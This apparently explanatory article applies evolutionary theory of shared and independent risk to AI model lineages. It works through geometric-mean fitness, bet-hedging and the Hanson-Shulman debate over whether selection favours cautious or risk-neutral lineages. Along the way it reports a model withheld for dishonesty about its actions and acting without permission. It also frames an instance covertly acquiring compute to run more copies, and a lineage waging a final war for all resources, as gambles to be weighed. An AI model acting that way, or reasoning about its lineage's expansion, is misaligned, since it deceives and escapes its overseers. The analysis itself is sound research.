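# Shared risk among AI copies and the risk attitudes that selection would favor

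## What are AI copies, lineages and shared risks?

Shared risk among AI copies is the exposure of many running copies of one AI model to the same success or failure at the same time. A company that sells access to a language model runs many identical copies at once, so they all share any flaw. Evolutionary biologists and economists have shown mathematically that, in organisms, shared risk selects for a different attitude to gambling than risks that strike individuals separately. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, trace the basic result to a 1969 paper by Lewontin and Cohen. The same question arises for AI models and for the agents that developers build on them, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. The existing results are theorems about simplified populations, and applying them to AI is an inference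 that no known study tests from end to end.

### Weights, instances and lineages

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them until the program that uses them produces useful text or actions. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own inputs and task. One instance may be repairing a company's payroll software while another, with the same weights, answers a student's question about Kant. An instance is also distinct from the machine it runs on. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article about which AI to hold responsible for a harm, points out that a single conversation can jump between chips on different continents.

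Developers also make new models by fine-tuning, which means starting from an existing model's weights and continuing the training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions. A base model is a trained model from which developers make several fine-tuned models or agents. A lineage is a model together with its copies and the later models derived from it.

Some lineages are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. One of IBM's Granite language models had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five were fine-tuned models and the other 13 were compressed versions, which store the same weights less precisely. Only two of the 18 had children.

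Models in these trees inherit what their ancestors learned. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) built 25 small trees and tried to identify each model's parent without looking at any weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit the increase. Given those examples, the method used this increase to pick the right parent 74% of the time, while guessing would be right at most one time in six. Descendants also inherit weaknesses. Ogawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which hostile prompts tuned against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts tuned against unrelated models did.

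An AI lineage is only partly like a biological family tree. A bacterium has to build a second cell before it can divide, and it sometimes makes errors in copying its genes. Copying a model takes a file transfer and a free computer, and the copy is exact. As *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) notes, the end of one instance need not be the end of the others. Whoever copies an agent may copy the weights alone, the weights with their standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far, which lets the copy keep what the original learned while working. A stored file can also be used to restore a model long after its last instance stopped, so extinction is less final for a model than for a species.

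Models also change between generations differently from asexual organisms. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels that accompany each model, such as its license, languages and task, and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random mutation in an asexual species would produce the reverse, because each sibling would mutate independently. Developers apparently push sibling models in the same direction, for example from many languages toward English alone. People write these labels, so the finding is better evidence about what developers want than about how the models behave. Some developers also merge several models into one, which gives the child more than one parent, though merges are rarer than other kinds of derivation.

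### The conditions for selection

Nothing in the logic of natural selection requires genes. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to a skeleton that applies at many levels of biological organization, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most cited summary of the subject. It has three conditions:

- **Variation:** the individuals in a population differ from one another.
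- **Differing success:** some variants survive and reproduce better than others.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents in that success, so that a type with many descendants tends to have offspring who also leave many.

A million identical AI instances cannot evolve among themselves, because there is no variation between them. If one does well by chance and later copies don't inherit its advantage, the population stays the same. Whether AI development as a whole meets the conditions for evolution is a separate, partly empirical question.

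Fitness measures a type's success. For AI, it means the number of copies, or the amount of compute (computing power), that a type leaves in the next round. A round might be the time between one release and the next. Biologists often define fitness relative to the competition. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, divides a type's reproductive success by the population's average. The difference between absolute and relative fitness matters when resources are limited. If two models each account for half of all running copies, and one doubles its numbers while the other stays the same, the first model's share rises only from a half to two thirds.

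### Shared and independent risk

Shared risk, which economists call aggregate risk, is risk whose outcome is the same for all copies at once. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI cancelled the release because the model was not always honest with users about what it had done and would push ahead on a task without asking for permission. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The cancellation applied to every copy that customers would have run, and good conduct by any one instance could not have changed that.

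A government order can have the same effect on a model already in use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from distributing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. According to Fortune (2026), the company argued that it had to disable both models for everyone, while its older Claude models kept running. About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, according to a follow-up by Fortune (2026). Ruin means a loss from which a lineage cannot recover, so withdrawing every copy is ruin only if the withdrawal is permanent.

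Independent risk, which economists call idiosyncratic risk, is risk whose outcome is separate for each copy. For example, a swindler may talk an agent that handles a shop's refunds into paying for goods that nobody returned. The shop loses money and may drop the agent, but the thousands of other instances serving honest customers are unaffected. Arbel and colleagues imagine a more elaborate case, in which a criminal's AI agents lay a trap for a single Claude instance that is only trying to speed up somebody's home internet.

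Most real risks probably lie between these. The swindler reached one instance by chance, but the gullibility was in the weights that all the copies share, so every copy is vulnerable once the trick circulates. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far two copies' outcomes move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. A monoculture is an arrangement in which many users or agents rely on the same model or on closely related ones, which exposes the users to the copies' shared risk.

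### Two kinds of average

An example from Frank shows why variation in success matters. One individual has two offspring, and each of those has two, making four grandchildren. Another has three offspring, and each of those has one, making three grandchildren. Both families have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of two offspring per generation, since (2 + 2)/2 and (3 + 1)/2 both equal 2. The first family has more grandchildren because reproduction multiplies across generations, and 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

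The average that fits a multiplying process is the geometric mean, the constant growth factor that gives the same final size as a series of varying factors. For the second family it is √3, or about 1.73, because 1.73 × 1.73 is about 3. For growth factors r₁ to r_T over T rounds the formula is

G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T)

Frank also gives an approximation for how much variation lowers the geometric mean. If the arithmetic mean is μ and the variance is σ², the geometric mean is roughly μ − σ²/2μ. In the second family μ is 2 and σ² is 1, so the approximation gives 1.75, close to the true value. It works best when the variation is small.

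Ruin is the extreme case. Growth factors of 10, 10 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of almost 7 but a geometric mean of zero, because nothing is left to multiply after the last round.

Frank thinks the slogan that evolution always favors the highest geometric mean misleads as often as it helps. One reason is that the penalty for variation depends on how strongly the outcomes of a type's members correlate.

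### Attitudes to risk

Heller and Nehama use a gamble that distinguishes the main risk attitudes. A population is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter of its size. The arithmetic mean of the two growth factors is 2.125, and the geometric mean is exactly 1.

A risk-neutral chooser ranks gambles by their average outcome alone, and so would take this one over any guaranteed growth factor below 2.125. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Logarithmic utility is one degree of risk aversion, in which every doubling is worth the same, so going from one copy to two counts for as much as going from a thousand to two thousand. Growing fourfold is two doublings and shrinking to a quarter is two halvings, so they cancel, and a chooser with logarithmic utility is indifferent between the gamble and staying the same size. Because the logarithm of the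 geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, maximizing average logarithmic utility amounts to maximizing the geometric mean. A chooser with logarithmic utility also refuses any gamble with some chance of total loss, whatever the prize, as long as there is an option without that risk, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Gamblers and investors call the same principle Kelly betting, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. In each round, the bettor stakes the fraction of their wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth after the bet. Over a long series of bets, this gives the highest growth rate, though not the highest average wealth.

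A population can also reduce its risk by having only some of its members gamble. Suppose half take Heller and Nehama's gamble, all winning or losing together, while the other half choose a safe option that keeps their numbers constant. The total population is then multiplied by either 2.5 or 0.625. The arithmetic mean falls from 2.125 to about 1.56, but the geometric mean rises from 1 to 1.25. This is called bet-hedging, which means giving up some average success to reduce the swings in a lineage's success.

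### Preferences, behavior and what selection leaves

An agent's preferences are its ranking of outcomes, and its behavior is what it does. Behavior does not always reflect preferences. For example, two trading agents may both turn down a risky deal, one because it ranks the deal low and the other because its operator's instructions forbid large trades. Selection affects both agents in the same way, because it depends only on how many copies each kind of behavior leads to. If developers withdraw the reckless variants of a model and keep the careful ones, the models still running will be careful, though no individual model has changed.

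The economist Robin Hanson argued in his essay *Evolved Desires* that selection robustly favors creatures with logarithmic preferences about risks to their whole lineage. One commenter objected that selection picks behavioral strategies rather than utility functions, because which strategy wins depends on how correlated the risk is. Hanson replied that a creature's preferences can treat the correlated and uncorrelated parts of a risk differently. For AI, the commenter's wording seems safer, at least to begin with, because developers and customers can observe what a model does but know much less about what, if anything, it prefers. Bet-hedging also supports that wording, since the half-and-half split is a property of the population, while each member either gambles or does not.

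Power-seeking, which means acquiring resources or influence beyond what people have granted, may be the gamble with the highest stakes for an AI lineage. Arbel and colleagues observe that agents need resources, above all compute, for almost any goal. An instance that quietly obtained more compute could run more copies of itself. If the developer found out, it might withdraw every copy of the model, including those that had not sought power. A lineage that never takes this risk forgoes the gains but avoids being withdrawn for this reason. Would selection favor cautious lineages or gamblers over many rounds of copying, release and withdrawal?

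## How does correlation between copies change which gamble selection favors?

The same gamble can spread through a population or disappear from it, depending on how many copies share each outcome. If every copy draws its own outcome, a large population of gamblers grows at the arithmetic mean of the outcomes. If all copies share one draw, the population grows at the geometric mean, which is lower. Lewontin and Cohen showed this in 1969, and Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, worked out what it implies for an animal's evolved attitude to risk.

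In an imaginary example, two types of coding agent differ in one inherited habit. Agents of the risky type rewrite large parts of a customer's software without asking, and agents of the safe type make small changes. After each round, customers decide how many copies to run in the next. A risky act leaves 3 copies if the rewrite works and 0.5 if it fails (one copy for every two disappointed customers), and the two outcomes are equally likely. A safe act always leaves 1.4 copies. The risky act has an arithmetic mean of (3 + 0.5)/2 = 1.75 and a geometric mean of √(3 × 0.5), or about 1.22, so the safe act's 1.4 lies between them.

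### From one round to many

Let N₀ be the number of copies of a type at the start, and let W₁, W₂ and so on be the average number of copies that each copy leaves in rounds 1, 2 and so on. After T rounds the type has

N_T = N₀ × W₁ × W₂ × … × W_T

copies. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the average growth per round, measured in logarithms, is

(ln N_T − ln N₀)/T = (ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln W_T)/T

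By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from one distribution approaches the expected value. If the odds stay the same and one round's luck does not affect the next, the right-hand side therefore approaches E[ln W], the expected logarithm of W. Raising e to that power gives the geometric mean of W. *On geometric mean fitness*, a reply to two critics of the geometric mean, gives the derivation in this form.

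So far nothing depends on whether the copies share their risk. That enters through W.

Suppose first that each rewrite succeeds or fails for reasons specific to one customer's software. Then W is the average of many independent draws, and the law of large numbers applies again, this time across the copies within a round. One copy's outcome has a standard deviation of 1.25, but the average over 10,000 copies has a standard deviation of only 0.0125, so W is very close to 1.75 in every round. Its geometric mean over many rounds is therefore also very close to 1.75, and the risky type outgrows the safe one.

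Now suppose that all the rewrites succeed or fail together, because they depend on one skill that the model either has or lacks for that round's software. The ten thousand copies share a single draw, so their results don't average out within the round, and W is either 3 or 0.5. The expected logarithm is ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 0.5 = ½ ln 1.5, or about 0.203. This gives a growth factor of 1.22, so selection favors the safe type.

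After 20 rounds, one safe copy has about 840 descendants. A risky copy in a large population with independent draws has about 72,600 on average. If the draws are shared, a risky copy has about 58 descendants after ten wins and ten losses. The expected number under shared draws is still about 72,600, because the expected factor in each round is still 1.75. However, most of that average comes from a few histories with unusually many wins, so a typical lineage ends up far below it.

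A limit on total compute would not overturn the result, as long as scarcity cuts the numbers of risky and safe copies by the same proportion. The ratio of risky to safe copies would still be multiplied each round by the ratio of their growth factors.

Biologists' examples have the same structure. *Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) describes a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two. Each nest floods half the time, independently of the others. Splitting the eggs makes her own success less variable, but it makes no difference to selection in a large population, because one-nest mothers who keep both eggs make up for those who lose both. If building a second nest even slightly reduces the average number of surviving offspring, selection favors one nest.

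When weather affects every plant at once, selection favors the type with the highest geometric mean number of offspring, even if its arithmetic mean is lower. In another of their examples, a dry-year specialist averages 0.79 offspring (on a scale where the best result is 1), a wet-year specialist averages 0.80, and a generalist produces 0.785 every year. The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean but still replaces both specialists, because their geometric means are only 0.762 and 0.775.

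### When copies share only some of their luck

One way to model a partly shared risk is to have all the risky copies share one draw with probability c in each round, and draw separately otherwise. For example, a change to a popular programming tool might make every rewrite work or every rewrite fail in some rounds, while in other rounds each rewrite's success depends on its customer. Any two risky copies then have identical outcomes in a fraction c of rounds and independent outcomes in the rest, so their correlation, ρ, equals c.

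In rounds with separate draws the population grows by 1.75, and in rounds with a shared draw it grows by 3 or 0.5. The expected logarithm of growth is therefore

(1 − c) · ln 1.75 + c · ½ · ln 1.5

The risky and safe types grow equally fast when this equals ln 1.4. Solving for c gives

c = (ln 1.75 − ln 1.4) / (ln 1.75 − ½ ln 1.5) = 0.223 / 0.357 ≈ 0.63

Below a correlation of about 0.63 selection favors the risky act, and above it the safe one.

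That threshold applies only to this pair of acts. If the safe act left 1.6 copies, the threshold would be about 0.25, and if it left 1.3, about 0.83. If it left more than 1.75 or less than 1.22, correlation would not change which act selection favors. A later section reports measurements of how much AI copies fail together, but determining what selection favors also requires estimates of the payoffs.

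Robson's rule covers any mixture of the two kinds of risk. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains it as a calculation in two stages. For each state of the world that all members of a type share, such as a harsh winter, take the ordinary average of their outcomes. Then take the logarithm of each of those averages, and average the logarithms over the possible states. In symbols, if state s has probability π_s and the type's average success in that state is W_s, its long-run growth is

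Σ π_s ln W_s

Independent luck is averaged before the logarithm is taken, so it carries no penalty. Shared luck is averaged afterward, and does.

Robson's rule conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, in which the value of a gamble depends only on its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under Robson's rule, the value also depends on who else has the same luck. Selection can even favor a gamble that is worse for the individual. Suppose one act leaves 2.9 or 0.4 copies with equal chances, drawn independently for each individual, and another leaves 3 or 0.5 with equal chances, on a single draw that everyone shares. The independent act is worse in both the good case and the bad case, but its growth factor is 1.65, compared with 1.22 for the shared act. Robson found that evolved preferences could lead to such choices. The conflict disappears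 if the environment never changes, and selection then favors whichever type has the most offspring on average.

*Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) suggests that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. The mathematics does not depend on this guess about human psychology.

The correlation at which the risky and safe types break even also depends on how copies share their luck. Suppose no round has a single draw for everyone. Instead, good and bad rounds are equally likely, and 92% of rewrites succeed in good rounds but only 8% in bad ones. The risky type's population is then multiplied by 2.8 in a good round and 0.7 in a bad one, and since 2.8 × 0.7 = 1.4², its long-run growth matches the safe type's. The two types break even here at a correlation of 0.71 between copies, compared with 0.63 in the earlier version. The earlier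 figure is lower because that version concentrates the shared luck in fewer but more extreme rounds, and extreme losses reduce the logarithm of growth disproportionately.

### Splitting the variance

A simpler formula gives up some accuracy in return for needing only three numbers. Frank and Slatkin (1990), in *Evolution in a variable environment*, divided the variance in a type's success into two parts: how much each individual's success varies, and how closely individuals' successes correlate. If each of n copies has an outcome with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

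σ²/n + (1 − 1/n) · ρσ²

As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ², so adding copies removes the independent part of the risk but not the shared part.

If n copies had independent outcomes, the variance of their average would be σ²/n. Setting this equal to ρσ² gives n = 1/ρ, which Frank calls the effective sample size and which here is the effective number of copies. At a correlation of 0.1, a million copies average out risk about as well as ten independent ones. In the coding example, the effective number at the flip point is only 1.6.

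The formula for the geometric mean, μ − σ²/2μ, applies to the swings in a type's average success. Replacing the variance with ρσ² gives

growth factor ≈ μ − ρσ²/(2μ)

Starrfelt and Kokko derive it by writing the type's success in a round as μ(1 + x), where x is the proportional deviation from the mean. They replace ln(1 + x) with x − x²/2, which is accurate when x is small. On average x is zero and x² is ρσ²/μ², so the expected logarithm is about ln μ − ρσ²/(2μ²). They then convert back from logarithms by approximating e^y as 1 + y for small y, which gives μ − ρσ²/(2μ).

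For the risky act, μ is 1.75 and σ² is 1.5625. Its approximate growth factor is 1.75 − 0.446ρ, which falls to 1.4 at a correlation of about 0.78. In the exact calculation, selection stopped favoring the risky act at a correlation near 0.63.

| Correlation (ρ = c) | Effective number of copies | Exact growth factor | Approximate growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.60 | 1.64 |
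| 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 0.78 | 1.3 | 1.32 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.30 |

The approximation is inaccurate because the swings are large. A win or a loss moves the outcome by 1.25 from a mean of 1.75, so x is plus or minus 0.71. The full series for ln(1 + x) continues with x³/3 − x⁴/4 and higher powers. The odd powers cancel between wins and losses, but the even-power terms are all negative, so omitting the later ones understates the penalty. At full correlation the true penalty is 0.357 in logarithms, but the approximation gives only 0.255. Converting back from logarithms introduces an error in the opposite direction, which offsets part of this one. Without that second error, the flip would appear at a correlation of 0.87.

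The short formula therefore wrongly predicts that gambling would spread in this example at correlations between 0.63 and 0.78, where caution wins. For outcomes of 1.85 and 1.65, the error would be negligible. The formula is still useful because it shows that a type can reduce the penalty either by making each copy's success steadier or by making the copies' successes less correlated.

### Why shared ruin is different

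If a failed rewrite instead leaves no copies and a success still leaves 3, the risky act's arithmetic mean falls to 1.5, which is still higher than the safe act's 1.4.

If the draws are independent, about half the copies in a large population disappear each round, the rest triple, and the total grows by half. Only small populations face a serious risk of extinction. A lineage that starts from a single copy has about a 62% chance of eventually dying out, but one that starts from ten copies has less than a 1% chance, because all ten lines would have to die out. Robson allowed for such early extinctions in the 1996 model. Under independent risk, the type with the highest average number of offspring still prevails, provided the population as a whole survives.

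With shared draws, the first failure ends the gambling lineage. It survives ten rounds only if it wins all ten, a 1 in 1,024 chance, so it almost certainly goes extinct. If it does survive, it has 59,049 copies. Its average size over all possible histories is therefore about 58 copies, twice the safe type's 29.

Ruin that is only partly shared still ends the lineage eventually. If copies share a draw in one round in ten, the chance of a fatal round is 5%, and the lineage lasts 20 rounds on average. In the long run, selection favors the safe act at any value of c above zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The short formula wrongly puts a flip point at a correlation of 0.13, so it would count the gamble as a good one at 0.1.

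Yet the gamble can also be worth taking at the same correlation of 0.1. Suppose that about 66% of copies succeed in good rounds and 34% in bad ones, and that the rest leave nothing. The population is then multiplied by 1.97 or 1.03 each round, and the geometric mean of 1.42 is higher than the safe option's 1.4. Ruin depends on whether one event can reach every copy, and you can't tell that from the correlation between two copies.

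The withdrawal of a whole AI model is a shared failure that leaves no copies running. If the developer later restores the model, the zero in the calculation becomes a small number, but the flip point stays low. If a shared failure leaves one copy in a thousand, the flip point is only about 0.02.

A lineage exposed to ruin can look successful for a long time before it is ruined. Robson retells an example by the economist Theodore Bergstrom about squirrels that gather nuts for the winter. Gathering is dangerous, so squirrels that store enough for a long winter have a one-half chance of surviving the fall, while those that store only enough for a short winter have a three-quarters chance. Any long winter kills every squirrel that stored too little. However rare long winters are, a type that always stores too little must eventually die out.

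Suppose each winter has a 1% chance of being long. Until a long winter comes, the ratio of light storers to heavy storers grows by a factor of 1.5 every year. There is an 82% chance that 20 years pass without a long winter, and by then the ratio has grown more than 3,000-fold. An observer with only those 20 years of data would conclude that selection favors storing little. A type whose members store different amounts can do better than either of these types, as the later section on variety discusses.

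The effect of a shared loss also depends on how suddenly it happens. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* models populations that grow continuously instead of in rounds, and separates two shared risks: environmental variations, which change birth and death rates, and natural disasters, which suddenly cut the population. When growth is continuous, the logarithm of population size rises by the sum of the net growth rates over time. Shared swings in those rates therefore average arithmetically and reduce long-run growth no more than independent ones do. A disaster multiplies the whole population by a fraction at once, so the geometric penalty applies again. If this carries over to AI, a slow drift of customers toward a rival may select for caution less strongly than the sudden withdrawal of a model would.

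### Where the geometric mean misleads

Frank distrusts the slogan about the geometric mean for several reasons. The most common mistake is probably to calculate the geometric mean for one individual and assume that selection maximizes it.

One of Frank's examples shows how this goes wrong. An animal can gather food in two ways. One yields 1.0 on average and the other 0.98, each with a variance of 0.1, and the two vary independently. An animal that uses only the better method has a geometric mean of about 0.95. If it splits its effort 60 to 40, its average yield falls slightly, to 0.992, but the variance falls by almost half, and its geometric mean rises to 0.966. By the slogan, selection should favor the split. But if the population is large and different animals' luck is unrelated, the type's total yield is steady even if no animal splits its effort. Selection then favors the higher arithmetic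 mean, and the animals that use only the better method take over.

People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose an agent spends part of each job on a weaker backup method to avoid an occasional bad result. If thousands of other copies have independent luck and customers reward average quality, selection would remove this habit, even though it looks prudent when considering a single customer.

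Frank's other objections concern competition. Frank argues that the penalty for variable success is larger for a common type than for a rare one, which affects when selection favors gambling. The section on high-variance gambling covers this.

The result also depends on the simple model's assumption that each generation replaces the last all at once. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) modeled populations in which parents of different ages live side by side, and found conditions under which shared risk to the fertility of the young *raises* the population's growth rate. Shared risk to the fertility of the old lowers it. Several generations of an AI model often run at the same time, so selection may not disfavor shared risk in every AI lineage, though nobody seems to have worked out which parts of a model's commercial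 life would correspond to youth and old age.

The size and lifespan of a population also matter, because the law of large numbers gives no guarantee for a handful of copies or rounds. *On geometric mean fitness* cites a model of reef fish that compete for a limited number of sites. When there are few sites, a rare type's chance of eventually taking over predicts its success better than the geometric mean does, but the geometric mean's predictions become accurate as the population grows. The reply also describes a case in which the type that must eventually win spends a long time with a substantial chance of being nearly extinct.

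For AI, the difficulty is usually too few rounds rather than too few copies, since popular models run in very large numbers. If a round is the time between releases, a lineage might go through 20 rounds in about a decade. With fully shared draws, the risky coding agents need at least 12 wins in 20 rounds to finish ahead of the safe ones, and they have about a 25% chance of doing so. Over 100 rounds, they need at least 58 wins, and the chance falls to about 7%.

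## Does selection favor logarithmic preferences, even for a final gamble?

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, disagreed about how boldly the winners of a long competition would gamble. Hanson thought selection favors logarithmic preferences about risks that a whole lineage shares. Shulman thought it favors lineages that value their final share of the reachable resources linearly, so that twice the share is worth twice as much. For shared gambles that recur many times, the mathematics supports Hanson's prediction of cautious behavior. It does not settle how a surviving lineage would treat a gamble it believed to be its last, because no earlier round can have tested for that.

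### The exchange

Hanson published *Evolved Desires* on December 5, 2008, during an online debate about whether AI might improve itself explosively. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with replies from Shulman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book's notes list Shulman's two original essays, from November 2008, as private posts, so the main record of the argument is Hanson's quotations and Shulman's replies.

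Shulman imagined a lineage that could destroy all other life in the solar system before any colonizing probes escaped. He argued that for such a lineage, a 1% chance of taking everything is worth as much as a peaceful, even division of the resources with 99 others. Hanson was answering predictions like this, that evolved competitors would fight terrible wars because they would be risk-neutral about the result.

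If losing Shulman's war meant extinction, a lineage with logarithmic preferences would refuse to fight unless it was certain to win. If the losers kept a ten-thousandth of the resources, it would fight only with a better than even chance of winning. The linear lineage would still fight with about a one in a hundred chance.

### Does a long future turn other preferences into the logarithm?

Hanson's argument starts from the fact that growth multiplies. Suppose a lineage's resources grow by a factor r₁ in the first period, r₂ in the second and so on up to r_N. Let U be its preferences about the final total, and u the preferences that it should apply to a single period's growth. Hanson wrote

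U(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(r_N)

and claimed that for a wide range of U, u approaches the logarithm as N grows, as long as the periods are not perfectly correlated. If so, even a lineage that cared only about its position in a trillion years would treat each battle along the way with logarithmic caution.

As a claim about final preferences in general, this is wrong. Taken literally, the equation holds only if U is itself a logarithm, since only logarithms turn every product into a sum. Linear preferences about final size never drift toward the logarithm. When the periods are independent, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values:

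E[r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N] = E[r₁] × E[r₂] × … × E[r_N]

Picking the gamble with the highest arithmetic mean in every period therefore maximizes expected final size, no matter how many periods remain.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, used a numerical example to make this objection in the comments on Hanson's post. In his example, a species lives through 3,000 periods. In each period, a cautious creature leaves 100 offspring, while a gambler has an even chance of leaving 1 or 1,000. All gamblers in the same period get the same outcome, and outcomes in different periods are independent.

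The cautious type ends with 100³⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰⁰⁰, descendants per founder. The gamblers average 500.5 offspring per period, so their expected final number is about 10⁸⁰⁹⁸. Dai counted only the history in which the gamblers win all 3,000 times. That history has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰³, but its final population is so large that it accounts for about 5% of the gamblers' expected number, which is far more than the cautious type's total.

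In a typical history the gamblers win half the time and end with about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰ descendants, far fewer than the cautious type. To finish ahead they need more than 2,000 wins, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵. The average result already differs greatly from the typical one after only 30 periods. By then the gamblers' expected number of descendants is about 10²¹ times that of the cautious type, but they have only a 2% chance of being ahead.

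Hanson's conclusion holds up better if the lineage cares about its share of the total instead of its size, and both Hanson and Shulman described a share. A share cannot exceed 100%, so a few extremely lucky histories can't outweigh all the others. If equal numbers of gamblers and cautious creatures start Dai's game, the gamblers' expected share after 30 periods is about 3.5%. A lineage with linear preferences about its final share would do far better by playing safe, and an observer could easily mistake its preferences for logarithmic ones.

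### Two meanings of "selected for"

Which type wins in Dai's example depends on how success is defined. The gamblers win if success means having the largest expected number, and the cautious win if it means almost certainly ending up more numerous. Dai accepted that the theorem Hanson relied on holds under the second definition.

That theorem comes from Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*. Sinn calls a preference selectively dominant if, with a probability that approaches one over time, every rival population shrinks toward zero relative to the population with that preference. Earlier authors, including Robson, had asserted that maximizing the expected logarithm of growth has this property, and Sinn proved it.

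Let type A maximize the expected logarithm of its growth factor in each generation, and let B be any type that does worse by this measure. A's expected lead, in logarithms, grows in proportion to the number of generations, T. If luck is independent between generations and its variance stays bounded, the standard deviation of the lead grows only in proportion to √T. Sinn applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall many standard deviations from its mean, to show that the chance that B keeps up with A shrinks to zero as T grows. In Dai's game, the inequality bounds the gamblers' chance of being level or ahead at 9/T, or 0.3% after 3,000 periods. This bound is very loose, but it is enough for the proof.

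Sinn rejects the expected number as a guide to selection because the distribution of final sizes is so skewed. The expected number would matter if we could pool the inhabitants of an enormous number of separate worlds, because nearly all of those inhabitants would be gamblers from the luckiest worlds. In Dai's game, it would take more than 10⁷⁵ worlds to make one such success likely. AI development has only one history, so Sinn's definition seems better for predicting which models will be around.

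The theorem is narrower than its slogan because it assumes that all members of a type have the same luck within a generation and that growth factors never reach zero. Sinn treats extinction separately, as a risk that no amount of growth can offset.

Sinn's result also concerns numbers of offspring. It extends to wealth only if offspring are proportional to wealth, and Sinn expects more than logarithmic caution about large fortunes once fertility limits the number of offspring. Similarly, selection for logarithmic behavior about numbers of AI copies would imply greater caution about large sums of money if, past some point, more money stopped leading to more copies.

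### A finite universe and a last gamble

Shulman objected that the proofs assume an endless future. A lineage that keeps risking extinction is certain to die out only over infinitely many trials, but reachable resources are finite. Shulman concluded that selection would tend to favor linear preferences about success over a whole history.

A limit on resources changes what a linear lineage should do, often toward caution. Suppose a lineage holds 1% of everything within reach. In each round it can grow by a factor of 1.4 for certain, or take an even chance of tripling or dying out. With four rounds left, it maximizes its expected final share by gambling every time, which gives 5.1%, compared with 3.8% for never gambling. With ten rounds left, its best plan is to gamble once, which gives 31%, compared with 29% for never gambling. With 14 rounds left, it can reach 100% without gambling, so it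 should never gamble. A logarithmic lineage would refuse the gamble in all three cases, so the two kinds of lineage behave alike only when many rounds remain.

Hanson doubted that selection could produce a special attitude to the last gamble, because there has never been a series of last gambles in which creatures with the wrong attitude died out. Hanson thought the obvious extrapolation was that a creature with logarithmic preferences on every timescale so far will keep them on the longest one.

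Shulman replied that intelligent creatures with foresight don't need such a history. A creature that directly values total success can work out when caution helps and stop being cautious as soon as the last gamble arrives, without waiting for mutation and selection. Hanson answered that this assumes a particular meaning of "total success". He asked why the true measure of it should be linear if selection favors the logarithm on every timescale on which it acts.

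Yudkowsky's comment on this seems to me the decisive one, though it supports neither side's prediction: selection needs visible differences in behavior.

Lineages with logarithmic preferences and lineages with linear preferences about a limited total can act identically for thousands of rounds. While they do, selection doesn't favor either over the other. Something other than selection for caution must therefore determine which of these preferences the survivors hold when the last gamble arrives. For an AI model, that would include how its training happened to generalize.

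Hanson's fallback position was that even a linear lineage would need to be rather confident that a conflict was the last one before gambling on it. In the example above, suppose the lineage with 1% of the resources thinks that this round is either the last or the first of many. It should take the even chance of tripling or dying out only if it is more than 99.8% sure that the round is the last, because if more rounds follow, it would eventually get everything by being patient. If winning brought all the resources at once, 51% confidence would be enough. Hanson's position is therefore reassuring about modest gambles, but much less so about a gamble for all the resources.

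Yudkowsky also pointed out that growth need not always be multiplicative. A small lineage might pay a rich and trustworthy partner to recreate its members in a billion years. Its later numbers would then depend on the contract, not on how many members had survived. Hanson replied that nobody had analyzed such worlds and that the real one had been "pretty multiplicative" so far. AI may be an exception, since a developer can restart a lineage from a stored file after its last running copy has stopped.

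### Groups that separate, and strategies without utility functions

Dai also objected to the assumption that all members of a lineage share the same luck, however large it grows. Descendants can move to different places and live in different ways. If a population splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, and each part has its own luck, the parts behave like individuals with independent risks, and the argument that selection favors caution no longer holds.

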